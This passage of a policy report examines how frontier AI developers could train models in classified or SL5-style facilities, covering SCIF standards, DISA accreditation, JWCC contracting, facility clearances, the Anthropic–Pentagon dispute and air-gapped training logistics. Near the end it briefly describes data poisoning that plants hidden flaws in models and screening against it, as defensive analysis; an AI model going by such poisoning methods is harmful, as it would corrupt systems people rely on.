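The rules for buildings differ between Secret and Top Secret regions. On Pentagon property, DISA requires a Secret region to be in a secure room approved for open storage, where classified material does not have to be locked in a safe when nobody is using it. At commercial sites, DCSA handles the facility clearance. A region that holds SCI must be in a SCIF built to ICD 705. A private developer that wanted to copy government practice would have to choose which of these standards to follow.

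ICD 705 and its technical standards cover walls, alarms, access control, soundproofing, and protection against leaking signals. The perimeter walls run from the true floor to the true ceiling so nobody can climb over them above a suspended ceiling. A wall only has to delay an intruder until guards respond to the alarm. The federal regulation 32 CFR 2001.43 gives guards 15 minutes to respond for Top Secret material in open storage if the site has other layers of protection around the room, and five minutes if it does not.

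The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* also calls for mantraps at every entrance. A mantrap is a small vestibule with two doors that cannot both be open at once, which stops an intruder from slipping in behind an employee. All hardware on the protected network would be inside "red zones", where protected information may be present. Equipment in "black zones" would have no network path to that information.

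TEMPEST is the government's name for protection against leaking electromagnetic signals. Computers, cables and power supplies give off faint signals that vary with the data they process, and an attacker with sensitive equipment nearby may be able to reconstruct some of that data. Builders block radio signals with metal shielding and filter the power lines. The draft SL5 standard would go further by putting machines that process protected weights in shielded racks.

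The draft suggests that ICD 705 may need updating, along with extra rules for AI data centers. A hall full of accelerators needs far more power and cooling than an office, and every duct, pipe and cable that enters is a potential gap in the walls and shielding. The draft also leaves open which parts of ICD 705 an AI developer needs. A company worried only about stolen weights and encryption keys could use fewer parts than one also worried about sabotage or stolen research ideas.

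### An example: adding accelerators to a Secret region

A provider that wants to install a cluster of a new type of accelerator in an authorized IL6 region first has to determine whether this is a significant change, meaning one that is likely to affect the security of the system. It probably is, because a new accelerator brings new firmware, new drivers and often a new network between the chips, all within the part of the service that the provisional authorization covers. Adding more machines of an existing type might not count as a significant change.

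The provider must give the Pentagon 30 days' notice of a significant change. Because FedRAMP does not cover classified information, the provider of a Secret region would most likely report directly to DISA. DISA would send the proposal to its authorizing official, to the customers using the region, and to the teams that defend their systems, who would all check whether the change could harm security. If the provider made an unapproved change that affected risk, DISA could revoke the authorization.

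Accreditation also depends on the building and the staff. If the cluster fits in a room that officials have already approved, that approval should still hold, but a new hall would need its own. Engineers from the chip maker who log in to the machines must be US citizens with the required background investigation, but the people who know a new chip best may not have clearances. Maintenance workers who have no electronic access to the systems can come in with an escort.

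For services in FedRAMP's catalog, an independent assessor retests the system after a significant change and writes a new report. A Secret region would follow the Pentagon's general risk management process and probably face a similar test. Each customer's authorizing official would then consider whether the change affected the customer's own ATO.

DISA does not set a deadline for its decision. An old article in the trade publication ExecutiveGov quoted the agency as saying that its assessment of a cloud service usually took three months. Reviewing one new cluster should involve less work, so a reasonable guess is one to four months, including the notice period, if the room and staff are ready. If that guess is right, the review accounts for only a small part of the roughly 13 months AWS took to bring the H100 to its Secret cloud.

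Later changes could restart the accreditation process. Likely examples are a firmware update that alters how the chips keep customers apart, a link to another network, or a move to another building. The provider must give six months' notice of a change in its ownership. Even if nothing changes, it must supply monthly vulnerability scans and undergo an annual assessment. AI developers often adjust drivers and network software, so they would want to agree with DISA in advance on which updates count as routine.

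### What an authorization certifies

An authorization means that assessors checked for the required controls and a named official accepted the remaining risk. Not every control has to be present. Providers can propose equivalents, which DISA judges case by case, and can follow a dated plan to fix what is missing. DISA describes its provisional authorization as an acknowledgement of risk, and ODNI describes an authorization as a decision to accept "a defined level of risk".

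Neither agency certifies that an attack would fail. According to Knox Systems, the independent assessors do run penetration tests, which are authorized attempts to break in. Passing one is useful evidence that a region can resist ordinary attackers, but much weaker evidence that it can resist an intelligence service that can prepare for years and use flaws the testers have never seen.

Accreditation also depends on what the provider tells the government. In 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had for nearly a decade used engineers in China to maintain Pentagon computer systems. US staff known as digital escorts supervised them but often lacked the expertise to judge their work. The security plan Microsoft gave the Pentagon in 2025, which ProPublica obtained, did not mention foreign engineers or operations in China. Microsoft says it disclosed the program, but top Pentagon officials said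 they had not known about it.

Microsoft designed the escort system to work around the IL4 and IL5 rule that staff be US citizens or permanent residents. The case therefore does not show that foreign engineers could reach a Secret region, where DISA requires citizens. But Secret regions undergo the same kind of review, which in this case missed a basic fact about who was maintaining the systems.

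### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon responded in September 2025 by limiting work on its cloud systems to people from "non-adversarial countries". Escorts must now understand the technology they supervise. Providers must also log each foreign engineer's country of origin, the commands they run and the settings they change, according to ProPublica. The ban became law in December 2025. The law covers direct and indirect access by people from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and it requires the defense secretary to brief Congress by June 2026, and then annually for three years, on how well the controls work.

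DISA had already raised its technical requirements in January 2025. It gave existing IL5 and IL6 services until the end of that year to adopt the latest revision of NIST's catalog, and 30 days to submit a plan for moving to the High baseline. The High baseline requirement affected leading providers, since the Pentagon's catalog on the DoD Cyber Exchange has listed AWS's Secret region as "IL6 moderate". According to Knox Systems, DISA published another release of its guide in December 2025, so some of the January requirements may have changed.

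Other reforms are meant to speed up approval. In March 2025 the General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, announced FedRAMP 20x, an effort to replace much of the written evidence with automated checks, starting with less sensitive services. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, a similar shift from periodic paperwork toward continuous monitoring. Automated checks could shorten the review of new software and perhaps of new accelerators, but a new Secret region would still need a contract, an approved building and cleared staff before DISA could authorize it.

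## How the Pentagon buys classified cloud through the JWCC contract

A provider cannot get a new Secret region accredited without a government contract that involves classified work, so how agencies buy cloud services largely determines which regions exist. Since 2013, the intelligence agencies and the Pentagon have moved from hiring one company to making several compete. The Pentagon's current contract, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), requires four companies to offer classified services but guarantees each only $100,000 of business.

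### From one supplier to several

In 2013 the CIA hired AWS to build a cloud for the intelligence agencies, in a deal reportedly worth up to $600 million over ten years. The next year AWS opened Top Secret-East, an air-gapped region that it would have had little reason to build without an agency that intended to use it.

The agencies wanted several suppliers for the successor, the Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E). They sent industry a draft in September 2019 and a revised draft, the Intelligence Community's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Statement of Work (SOW)* (2020), the following February. In November 2020 the CIA chose AWS, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM. Having five suppliers gives the agencies more bargaining power but makes each company less sure of earning back the cost of a region.

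The Pentagon first tried a single supplier. In October 2019 it awarded Microsoft the Joint Enterprise Defense Infrastructure (JEDI) contract, worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, accusing the Trump administration of tainting the competition, and the Pentagon canceled JEDI in July 2021 (Demarest, 2022, *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle picked for $9B JEDI successor*). If the government picked one company to build a region for AI developers, the losing bidders might also sue, and a delay of nearly two years would be damaging in a field that moves this fast.

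On December 7, 2022, the Pentagon awarded JWCC contracts to AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. The contracts cover unclassified, Secret and Top Secret services, and orders to the four companies together may not exceed $9 billion. The AWS contract, Washington Headquarters Services' *Solicitation/Contract/Order for Commercial Items* (2022), sets a three-year base period and two optional years, the second of which would end on December 7, 2027.

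### What the companies had to provide

Each company needed a Top Secret facility clearance by the time it won the contract. The Department of Defense's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability Performance Work Statement* (2023) then required it to offer Secret services within 60 days and Top Secret services within 180 days. Within 18 months it had to have at least three data centers at every classification level, two of them at least 400 miles apart and on separate power grids.

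AWS and Microsoft already ran regions at both classified levels, so the first deadlines probably put more pressure on Google and Oracle. The distance rule may help explain why AWS built a second Secret region, although it opened that region about 16 months after the 18-month deadline.

The companies had to pay for all this before they knew how much the Pentagon would buy. Presumably they expected many military offices to place orders over many years. A region for AI training would have only a few customers, and losing one could leave much of it idle.

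The Pentagon also gets unusual powers over the providers' systems. When it orders a change to fix a serious security flaw, the provider has eight hours to make it. Teams certified by the National Security Agency may attack both the government's and the provider's parts of the cloud, imitating what a hostile state could do. They can start with the access of an outsider, an insider, or someone who can touch the hardware but cannot log in. AI developers would benefit from the same kind of testing, which would be hard to arrange at a private facility.

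### How an office places an order

An Army office that wants to run an AI model on Secret data starts by describing what it needs. DISA's *Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) Contract Awarded* directs offices to an online interview tool that guides them through the process and prepares documents. The four companies then get a chance to compete for the work, unless an exception such as urgency applies.

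A contracting officer at DISA, which runs the contract, picks a winner and signs a task order, the agreement for that purchase. By mid-2026 this took 45 business days on average, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud* (2026). Other Pentagon contracting offices can sign their own task orders for a 1 percent fee.

The Army office can then start machines through the company's website. Each month the office pays a fixed unit price for what it has used, up to a spending limit. If the limit were $12 million, the company would have to warn the contracting officer when the bill reached $9 million and stop work before it passed $12 million. The office can also end the order at any time without penalty.

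JWCC prices are supposed to be no higher than the companies' commercial prices, though the contract refers to a schedule of premiums and fees that may apply to classified services. The wider goal in the work statement is "commercial parity", which means equivalent hardware, services and prices at every classification level. The companies have not achieved this for accelerators, which have reached the classified regions more than a year late.

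### How much the Pentagon has bought

Perez reported in the trade publication MeriTalk that JWCC orders totaled more than $3.9 billion "as of the last fiscal year". That probably means the year ending in September 2025, since DefenseScoop had reported a total of more than $3 billion in August 2025. By mid-2026 the Pentagon had placed over 200 orders, mostly for services at IL5 and IL6. Of these, only IL6 is for classified data, so the totals overstate the demand for classified regions.

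AFCEA quotes DISA's program manager, Alee Long, as saying the orders have a life-cycle value of "just over $7 million". That cannot be right, because it would average only $35,000 an order. She most likely meant $7 billion, which would fit under the contract's ceiling if it counts every year the orders could run. The $3.9 billion figure is safer to use.

The Pentagon has committed much less than these totals. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) puts the amount at about $1 billion, citing data from the contract tracker GovTribe. AWS received $564 million of it, Microsoft received $291 million, and Oracle and Google shared the rest. The gap probably exists because an order's total value includes future years the Pentagon has not yet funded.

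On either measure, JWCC is small by the standards of AI training. CoreWeave's order backlog is about 11 times JWCC's ceiling. Pentagon demand can support regions for databases and for running finished models, but it probably could not also fund frontier training clusters.

The Navy has started to combine its cloud purchases. It previously had a five-year agreement with AWS alone, worth about $724 million, according to ClearanceJobs' *Department of Defense Contracts Valued at $7 Million and Above*. In June 2026 the Neptune Cloud Management Office, which manages cloud services for the Navy and Marine Corps, announced one JWCC order with each of the four companies. The office expects larger orders to bring larger discounts. A group of AI developers could also negotiate as one buyer, but they would have to agree on who gets the accelerators first.

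### The next contract

DISA is replacing JWCC with the JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace (UCM), which has two parts. One of them, UCM Core, is for the largest cloud companies. DISA asked for offers in September 2026, due October 6. The ceiling is $21.6 billion over as many as ten years. Over the full ten years, that is about $2.2 billion a year, compared with $1.8 billion under JWCC, so the annual ceiling grows much less than the total.

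Edwards (2026) reports in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability UCM Core IDIQ* that any large US cloud provider can bid on the contract and that customers across the federal government could use it. DISA does not appear to have awarded the contract as of early December 2026. DISA had planned to begin making awards in 2027, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s JWCC follow-on would create cloud marketplace, expand AI and edge computing* (2026).

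The other part, UCM Premier, will cover software, smaller cloud companies and new technology suppliers. DISA expects to ask for offers in the first quarter of 2027 and award contracts in the third. One category is computing infrastructure from companies other than the cloud giants, and a specialist such as CoreWeave could presumably compete there.

The draft requirements for UCM Core call for AI services at all classification levels, including support for training models. DefenseScoop describes the training support alongside data labeling and deploying models in military operations, which suggests the Pentagon mainly wants to build or adapt models for its own use. Most of that work would not require a frontier-scale cluster.

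### Whether an AI developer could order

A private developer cannot buy anything through JWCC because only Pentagon contracting officers can place orders. The work statement allows "mission partners" outside the Pentagon to use the services, but only in connection with Pentagon operations, so a company training a commercial model would not normally qualify. UCM Core would extend access to other federal agencies, which would not help a private company.

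A military office could in theory order computing on a developer's behalf, but the developer might then lose control of its model. The contract reserves the government's rights to "all computational results" from its use of the services. As the formal customer, the government could argue that these results include the model's weights. When an order ends, there is a short period for retrieving government data, after which the provider must destroy any that remains in its cloud. Before training, a developer would want a written agreement that it owns the weights and will have time to remove them.

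The developer could instead sign its own contract with AWS or Microsoft. JWCC does not forbid this, but a provider needs permission from the responsible government authority before outside users can share the classified infrastructure that serves JWCC. So the first option, renting space in an existing region, depends on government approval even if the developer pays for everything. That approval could restrict who may use the machines and when.

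### Whether it can reserve a large cluster

Getting thousands of accelerators at the same time, on one network, would be a much bigger obstacle to a training run than its length. A military office with enough money could keep machines running for months, and most orders could continue for up to a year after JWCC itself expired.

Cloud companies usually solve this problem by letting customers reserve machines in advance. The 2022 JWCC terms bar the companies from listing reserved machines in their catalogs and rule out commitments that could last longer than a task order. The Pentagon said it might consider reservations for individual orders once it had worked out how to comply with spending and contract law. A federal agency generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet provided, so long commitments are harder for it than for a private company.

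The Pentagon may have relaxed this rule since. Long told AFCEA that DISA had adjusted the contract to remove obstacles for users, but she did not mention reservations. Even a reservation would not help if the region had too few accelerators. The companies must report to the Pentagon each month how many processor cores, including GPUs, are in use and how many are free, so officials should know much more about the available capacity than the public does.

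### What a training contract would need

A provider that builds a large cluster for one customer needs some assurance that the customer will stay. Suppose, for illustration, that the cluster costs $1 billion and has a useful life of four years. The provider would need to charge about $21 million a month to recover the purchase price, before power, staff and profit. A developer that trained for six months at that rate and then left would have covered $125 million, and the provider would lose the other $875 million unless it found another customer.

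A provider has far fewer possible customers for idle machines in a classified region than in an ordinary data center. JWCC also forbids a provider from moving classified equipment to a user outside the Pentagon without approval, and the provider may have to destroy some of it. Similar rules in a training region would make a provider even less willing to accept metered billing with no minimum.

The most important difference from JWCC would therefore be a guaranteed minimum purchase. The developer would pay for an agreed amount of computing over several years, even if it used less. AI developers already make large commitments like this to commercial providers. Several developers could share the commitment, but the contract would have to specify who would pay if one went bankrupt or withdrew.

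In return, the provider would have to reserve a specific cluster in one place, not just a number of accelerators. The contract would need to specify the type of chip, the speed of the network connecting the chips, and the date the whole cluster would be ready. It should also specify who pays if accreditation runs late. If the developer had to start paying on a fixed date, it could spend months paying for chips it was not allowed to use.

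A training contract would also need rules for interruptions. An urgent security fix could stop a run on thousands of machines, and the government might want the capacity for itself in an emergency. Developers regularly save copies of a partly trained model, so they would usually lose only hours of work in a short stop. If they lost the cluster for a month, they would want compensation or extra time afterward.

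For a new accredited region, the second option, a provider would probably need both the agency contract that accreditation requires and minimum purchase commitments from developers, which could pay for most of the accelerators. The government's share could be small, judging by JWCC, in which the four companies each accepted a guarantee of $100,000. But they were also competing for up to $9 billion in orders, and an agency with little work to place could not offer that much.

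The third option, private facilities, could rely on commercial contracts alone. Developers could agree on minimum purchases and reserved clusters without waiting for an agency to find funding or approve the tenants.

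## Which AI developers could legally use a classified region

A developer that wants its own contract for space in a classified region has to qualify under the rules for defense contractors, which require government work involving classified information. A commercial training run involves no such work, so no developer has a clear legal route today to train its own commercial model in an existing region. A developer could get in to work on a government project, which would require a facility clearance. Anthropic, at least, has obtained one, but the Pentagon's treatment of the company in 2026 showed that a cleared company can lose its place within months.

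### Why a company's own weights are not classified

Executive Order 13526, *Classified National Security Information* (2009), sets four conditions for classifying information. An official with classification authority must make the decision. The information must fall into one of eight categories, and the official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure would do. The government must also own or control the information, or it must have been produced by or for the government.

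Model weights could probably meet the first three conditions. One of the categories is "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security", and an official could easily describe the damage that a model that helps with cyberattacks or weapons could do. The last condition is the obstacle because a developer that pays for its own model owns the weights, no matter how dangerous an agency thinks the model is.

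A developer cannot get around this by volunteering its work for classification. A contractor that thinks it has produced something that should be classified must protect it and send it to the relevant agency, which has 30 days to decide. But if the information was developed outside a classified contract, the federal rules in eCFR's *§ 117.13 Classification* also require it to incorporate classified material that the contractor had already received, and the ownership condition still applies. An ordinary commercial model would meet neither condition.

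Weights could become classified in other ways. If an agency paid a developer to train a model for it, the weights would be produced for the government, which could then classify them. The Pentagon also has plans for developers to train on classified data. The resulting weights would probably be classified, because models can reproduce parts of their training data and contractors must mark anything that restates classified information in a new form. Nuclear secrets are also an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy classify privately generated information about nuclear weapons.

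Government control is the least certain of these routes because the order does not define the term. If the government owned the data center, as Nevo proposes for full-scale SL5 facilities, an agency might argue that it controlled the weights stored there. A developer would want its contract to rule out that claim.

Few developers would want their weights classified, because they could not then offer the model to the public. Access to classified information requires a clearance and a need for the information in some government function. A developer would be better off keeping its weights unclassified in a facility that meets classified standards. The contractor rules seem to allow this. They cover how to mark unclassified material found alongside classified material, and they allow a company to label its own information as proprietary. The section containing these provisions does not forbid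 keeping a company's unclassified files on a classified system.

The obstacle for a developer is therefore getting into a classified region. Before clearing a company, officials must find that it needs access to classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose. Protecting a commercial product from theft is not obviously such a purpose.

### AWS Secret Cloud for Industry

The nearest precedent for private companies using a classified region is AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which AWS launched on June 30, 2026. Contractors had usually bought and maintained their own computers for classified programs. With the new service, they can rent machines in the Secret-East region and pay for what they use. Amazon describes the work as "contractor-owned classified workloads", which probably means that the contractor runs the system and is responsible for it. The government still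 classifies the information.

DISA has granted the service a provisional authorization at IL6. Eligible customers include cleared defense contractors, federally funded research centers and certain university research centers. DCSA, the Pentagon agency for contractor security, oversees these customers under the same rules it applies to classified systems on their own premises. AWS guides each customer through DCSA's approval and then sets up a private network connection from the customer's existing secure facility.

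Northrop Grumman, which makes military aircraft and missiles, was the first user. Amazon says the company's initial project would otherwise have needed months of hardware purchasing. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads* reports that AWS expects to cut the time to set up a classified environment from months to days. That saving applies to the machines, and a company without a clearance would still have to get one first.

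The precedent is encouraging for AI developers in one respect, because AWS, DISA and DCSA worked for several years to find a way for private companies to use a region built for the government. Announcing the service, AWS vice president Dave Levy said each company gets its "own tenancy" in the same regions the Pentagon uses, according to MeriTalk. Amazon does not say whether this means separate hardware, which DISA requires for nonfederal customers at IL6.

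The service is for classified work, so a commercial training run would not qualify. It also does not appear to be designed for spending on the scale of such a run. AWS is offering customers a combined total of up to $20 million in credits over three years to help them move to the service, which is about a quarter of the reported cost of training GPT-4.

### Getting a facility clearance

A developer with a suitable government project would need a facility clearance under eCFR's *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. It cannot apply for one itself, so a government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. AWS or Microsoft could in principle sponsor it, but only if the developer were involved in such work.

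The company must be organized and located in the United States and have a record of lawful conduct. The executive in charge, the official responsible for facility security, and the official responsible for insider threats all need clearances, and the two officials must be US citizens. The company also needs enough cleared employees to carry out the rules day to day.

A developer that connected to a region from its own offices would separately need DCSA to agree that it could protect classified material in the space it used. The regulation allows contractors to store such material only to meet a government requirement.

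DCSA granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). A developer that found a sponsor today and took as long would be cleared in mid-2028. That estimate is weak because it rests on one case, and a Secret clearance might take less time. A developer might also be able to start some work earlier, because DCSA can grant an interim clearance while it finishes its investigation and can process some employees at the same time as the company.

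DCSA can also end a company's clearance once the company no longer needs access to classified information, and the company must then return or dispose of the classified material it holds. A developer that obtained its clearance through one small government project would have to keep finding others to retain it.

Several developers could apply together through a joint venture if they formed a company or partnership, but a contract between them would not be enough under the regulation. The venture would need its own classified contract or a sponsor for one it was bidding on. This could suit a new region for AI developers, because the venture could be the cleared entity that runs the facility. Any developer whose own staff needed classified access would still have to meet the clearance requirement.

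### Foreign owners

Officials must also be satisfied that no foreign owner or investor has too much power over the company. The eligibility test for this "foreign ownership, control or influence" has no fixed percentage. DCSA judges whether the foreign involvement would make a clearance "inconsistent with the national interest".

A company with this kind of problem can often reduce it by agreement. The strictest arrangements are voting trusts and proxy agreements. According to an older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), these require a foreign owner to hand most of its ownership rights to cleared US citizens whom the government has approved. That would be a large concession for an investor who had paid billions of dollars for a stake in an AI company.

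A special security agreement is another option, but officials may have to decide whether giving the company access to the most protected information serves the national interest. The Information Security Oversight Office, which oversees the classification system, says that for some categories, including SCI and nuclear weapons data, the agency that controls the information must also agree. A rule in the Federal Register (2020) removed the national interest step for certain companies from the US and allied defense industries.

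These rules don't necessarily exclude the leading developers. Before granting Anthropic the Top Secret clearance, DCSA must have concluded that any foreign stake in the company was acceptable or that the company had dealt with it. A developer that wants to remain eligible would be wise to check with DCSA before selling a large stake to foreign investors.

### Citizenship and AI research teams

The rules for individual employees would probably disrupt a developer's work more. Non-US citizens, including permanent residents, cannot get a security clearance. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* describes one exception, a Limited Access Authorization. It goes no higher than Secret, covers a single program, and ends when that program does.

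These authorizations are supposed to be rare, according to a copy of a Pentagon security checklist published by STIG Viewer (2025). The person must have an unusual skill that is urgently needed for a specific Pentagon requirement, and there must be no US citizen available who has a clearance or could get one. A leading AI researcher might well have such a skill, but a commercial training run is not a Pentagon requirement.

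Frontier AI companies employ many people from abroad. In a court declaration quoted by JBizNews' *Anthropic Faces Pentagon Scrutiny Over Foreign Workforce Risks*, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, wrote that Anthropic employs "a large number of foreign nationals" to build and support its models, including many from China. He said that other major AI companies working with the Pentagon might pose similar risks, but that their security practices and record of trustworthy behavior reduced those risks. Michael was defending the Pentagon in its lawsuit with Anthropic, so his comparison between companies deserves some caution, but his point about the workforce applies to the whole industry.

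No good public figure exists for the share of foreign nationals on the teams that train frontier models. If, for example, 60 people normally log in to a training cluster and 20 of them are not US citizens, those 20 could not get access to a Top Secret region. They could still write code outside and pass it to colleagues, but they could not look at a failing run directly. They may include the people who best understand a new training method.

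Restricting access to US citizens would be less of a problem if very few people had access to the weights, as some of the experts RAND interviewed wanted. A developer could also build a private facility and vet people itself, as described in the draft SL5 standard, without excluding everyone who isn't a US citizen.

### Shared classified workspaces

The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* cites a survey of more than 800 companies, in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The survey, published by the *Texas National Security Review* in January 2024, covered small businesses and large corporations, inside and outside the defense industry. The companies were describing obstacles to selling to the government, so their answers provide little evidence about demand for protected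 AI training.

The federation, a science policy group, says the problem arises because officials approve each facility for a particular customer and contract. A small company may spend years on a secure room before it knows whether it will win enough work to pay for it. Contracting officers know this and tend to choose companies that already have access.

The federation proposes a Pentagon pilot program for shared classified workspaces. An independent company would run the rooms and networks, and small businesses, universities and companies new to defense work would rent space there. The Pentagon would have 180 days to set up the program, which would end after five years. It would also have to send Congress a yearly list of open requests to accredit facilities, with the date of each. The federation expects setup to cost the government nothing, because it thinks private operators could earn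 enough from rent.

Congress supported the idea in laws for fiscal years 2018 and 2022, but the federation found little progress. Its draft bill would only partly help AI developers. A shared site could provide the accredited room from which a developer connects to a region, and it might spare smaller developers the cost of building their own. But the bill is for companies that already have classified contracts, so a developer would still need a sponsor and a clearance.

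### Anthropic and the need for government consent

Even a developer that meets all these requirements needs an agency that wants to work with it. An agency's willingness can change, as the May 2026 agreements to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks show. The Associated Press' *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* counted seven companies, but the full list has eight. Anthropic was not among them, although defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026), Anthropic had until recently supplied the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud. That claim seems inconsistent with Microsoft's earlier launch of OpenAI models in its own classified clouds, but the Pentagon clearly depended heavily on Claude.

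The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its models. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. He said he would otherwise either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without the restrictions, but Anthropic refused.

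On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove the products, but the move took slightly longer. Michael said on September 10 that about 90 percent of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

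The Pentagon argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military operations. In a memorandum supporting the designation, Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable its model or alter the model's behavior during a war. He also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or limit critical technology creates a risk even if it does not intend sabotage.

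Anthropic answered that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. It had offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. It also gave evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. That considerably weakens the sabotage argument, at least for models already installed, although a supplier could still decline to provide the next one.

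The courts have disagreed. On August 27, the California district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Two of the three judges found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating continued use of Claude as a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

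Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic says the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain of their legal position. The case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

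For a developer considering training in a classified region, the most worrying part of the episode is Hegseth's February announcement, which barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The California court found that the law gave him no such power. Read literally, the order would have stopped AWS, Microsoft and Google, which all have military contracts, from renting Anthropic any computing, classified or not. Nvidia signed one of the May agreements, so a similar order today could also cut off chips for a private facility.

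A final victory for Anthropic would not restore its access to classified networks. The California court said the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers, and the Pentagon could presumably also choose the tenants in a region that serves it. A developer would therefore want guaranteed time to finish a training run and remove its weights if the government withdrew its consent. The Pentagon allowed six months for removing Claude, but it did so for its own convenience, and a developer could not count on getting the same.

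## How a training run would work behind an air gap

A developer that gained access to an isolated facility, or built its own, would have to change how it trains models. Engineers at AI companies routinely download software and log in remotely when a run goes wrong. A developer could find substitutes for most of these habits behind an air gap, but the substitutes would take more time. Quick fixes to the code and spreading one run over several campuses would be the hardest to replace.

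The most detailed public rules for an air-gapped training facility are in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version from March 2026 that its drafters expect to revise. It describes an air-gapped network that can include offices and several data centers. The network contains one or more weight enclaves, where systems handle protected weights directly. Training, fine-tuning and running the model all happen inside an enclave. A developer renting in an existing Secret region would have to accept the region's air gap and clearance rules but could choose whether to add the enclave rules.

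The examples below use a model with one trillion weights, each stored in two bytes, so the weight file is 2 terabytes. Training can need 16 bytes per weight, so a full snapshot of the run would take up to 16 terabytes.

### Bringing in the data

Frontier training starts with a very large collection of text. Microsoft AI (2026) trained its MAI-Thinking-1 model on 30 trillion tokens from web pages, computer code, books, academic papers and news. At roughly four bytes per token, that is about 120 terabytes. Images and video can raise the total to petabytes (thousands of terabytes).

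The time to move a file is its size divided by the link's bandwidth. File sizes are in bytes and link speeds are in bits per second, so the size has to be multiplied by eight first.

| What moves | Size | At 1 megabit per second | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 gigabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file | 2 terabytes | 185 days | 4.4 hours | 27 minutes |
| Full snapshot of the run | 16 terabytes | 4 years | 36 hours | 3.6 hours |
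| 30 trillion tokens of text | 120 terabytes | 30 years | 11 days | 27 hours |
| Large collection with images and video | 1 petabyte | 254 years | 93 days | 9 days |

Nine days is a tolerable delay before a run that lasts months. The developer could also carry the data in by hand, since a petabyte fits on 50 drives of 20 terabytes each.

Screening would probably take longer than the transfer. An attacker can plant text on the public web that gives a model trained on it a hidden flaw, which is known as data poisoning. The draft therefore requires a staging area, physically separate from the internal systems, where all outside data stays until software has checked it. People then review what the software flags.

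Even a low flag rate would create a lot of work. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, 30 trillion tokens make 30 billion documents. If the software flagged one in 10,000, reviewers would have to read three million documents. At a minute each, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 people working for a year. The draft allows reviewers to check only a sample, which makes the job feasible but lets more through.

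The drafters also concede that the best available detection is not good enough against sophisticated attackers. They want developers to record which detector version checked each piece of data, so they can rescan it when detection improves. Rescanning helps with the next model, but if it finds poisoned text after a run has finished, the developer may have to retrain or try to remove the flaw from the finished model.

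### Signed code and slow debugging

In an ordinary cluster, an engineer who sees a run going wrong can log in, inspect the running program, change a few lines and restart. The draft prohibits interactive coding environments inside a weight enclave. Engineers have to test every program outside and sign it cryptographically before they bring it in. The accelerators check the signatures and run only signed code, including the small programs that carry out individual calculations.

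Even with signatures, an intruder who controlled the host computer could run approved operations in an order that leaks the weights. The draft offers two possible defenses. The chip's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or the developer could merge many small operations into larger ones and verify that those cannot leak data. Both would make the training code harder to change, and the draft leaves open whether either would work for training.

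The delay from signing grows with the number of attempts a fix takes. Suppose testing and signing each change takes two days, and engineers usually need five attempts to fix a difficult fault. A problem they might otherwise solve in an afternoon would then take ten days. The accelerators would sit idle throughout unless the developer could return to an earlier snapshot and continue with the old code.

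Rehearsal would avoid some of this. The draft lets developers use a confined environment with few privileges, elsewhere on the isolated network, to run code that has not passed full human review. A team could test its training program there on a small model and sign only the final version. But some faults appear only when thousands of accelerators work together on the full model, and those do the most damage if left unfixed.

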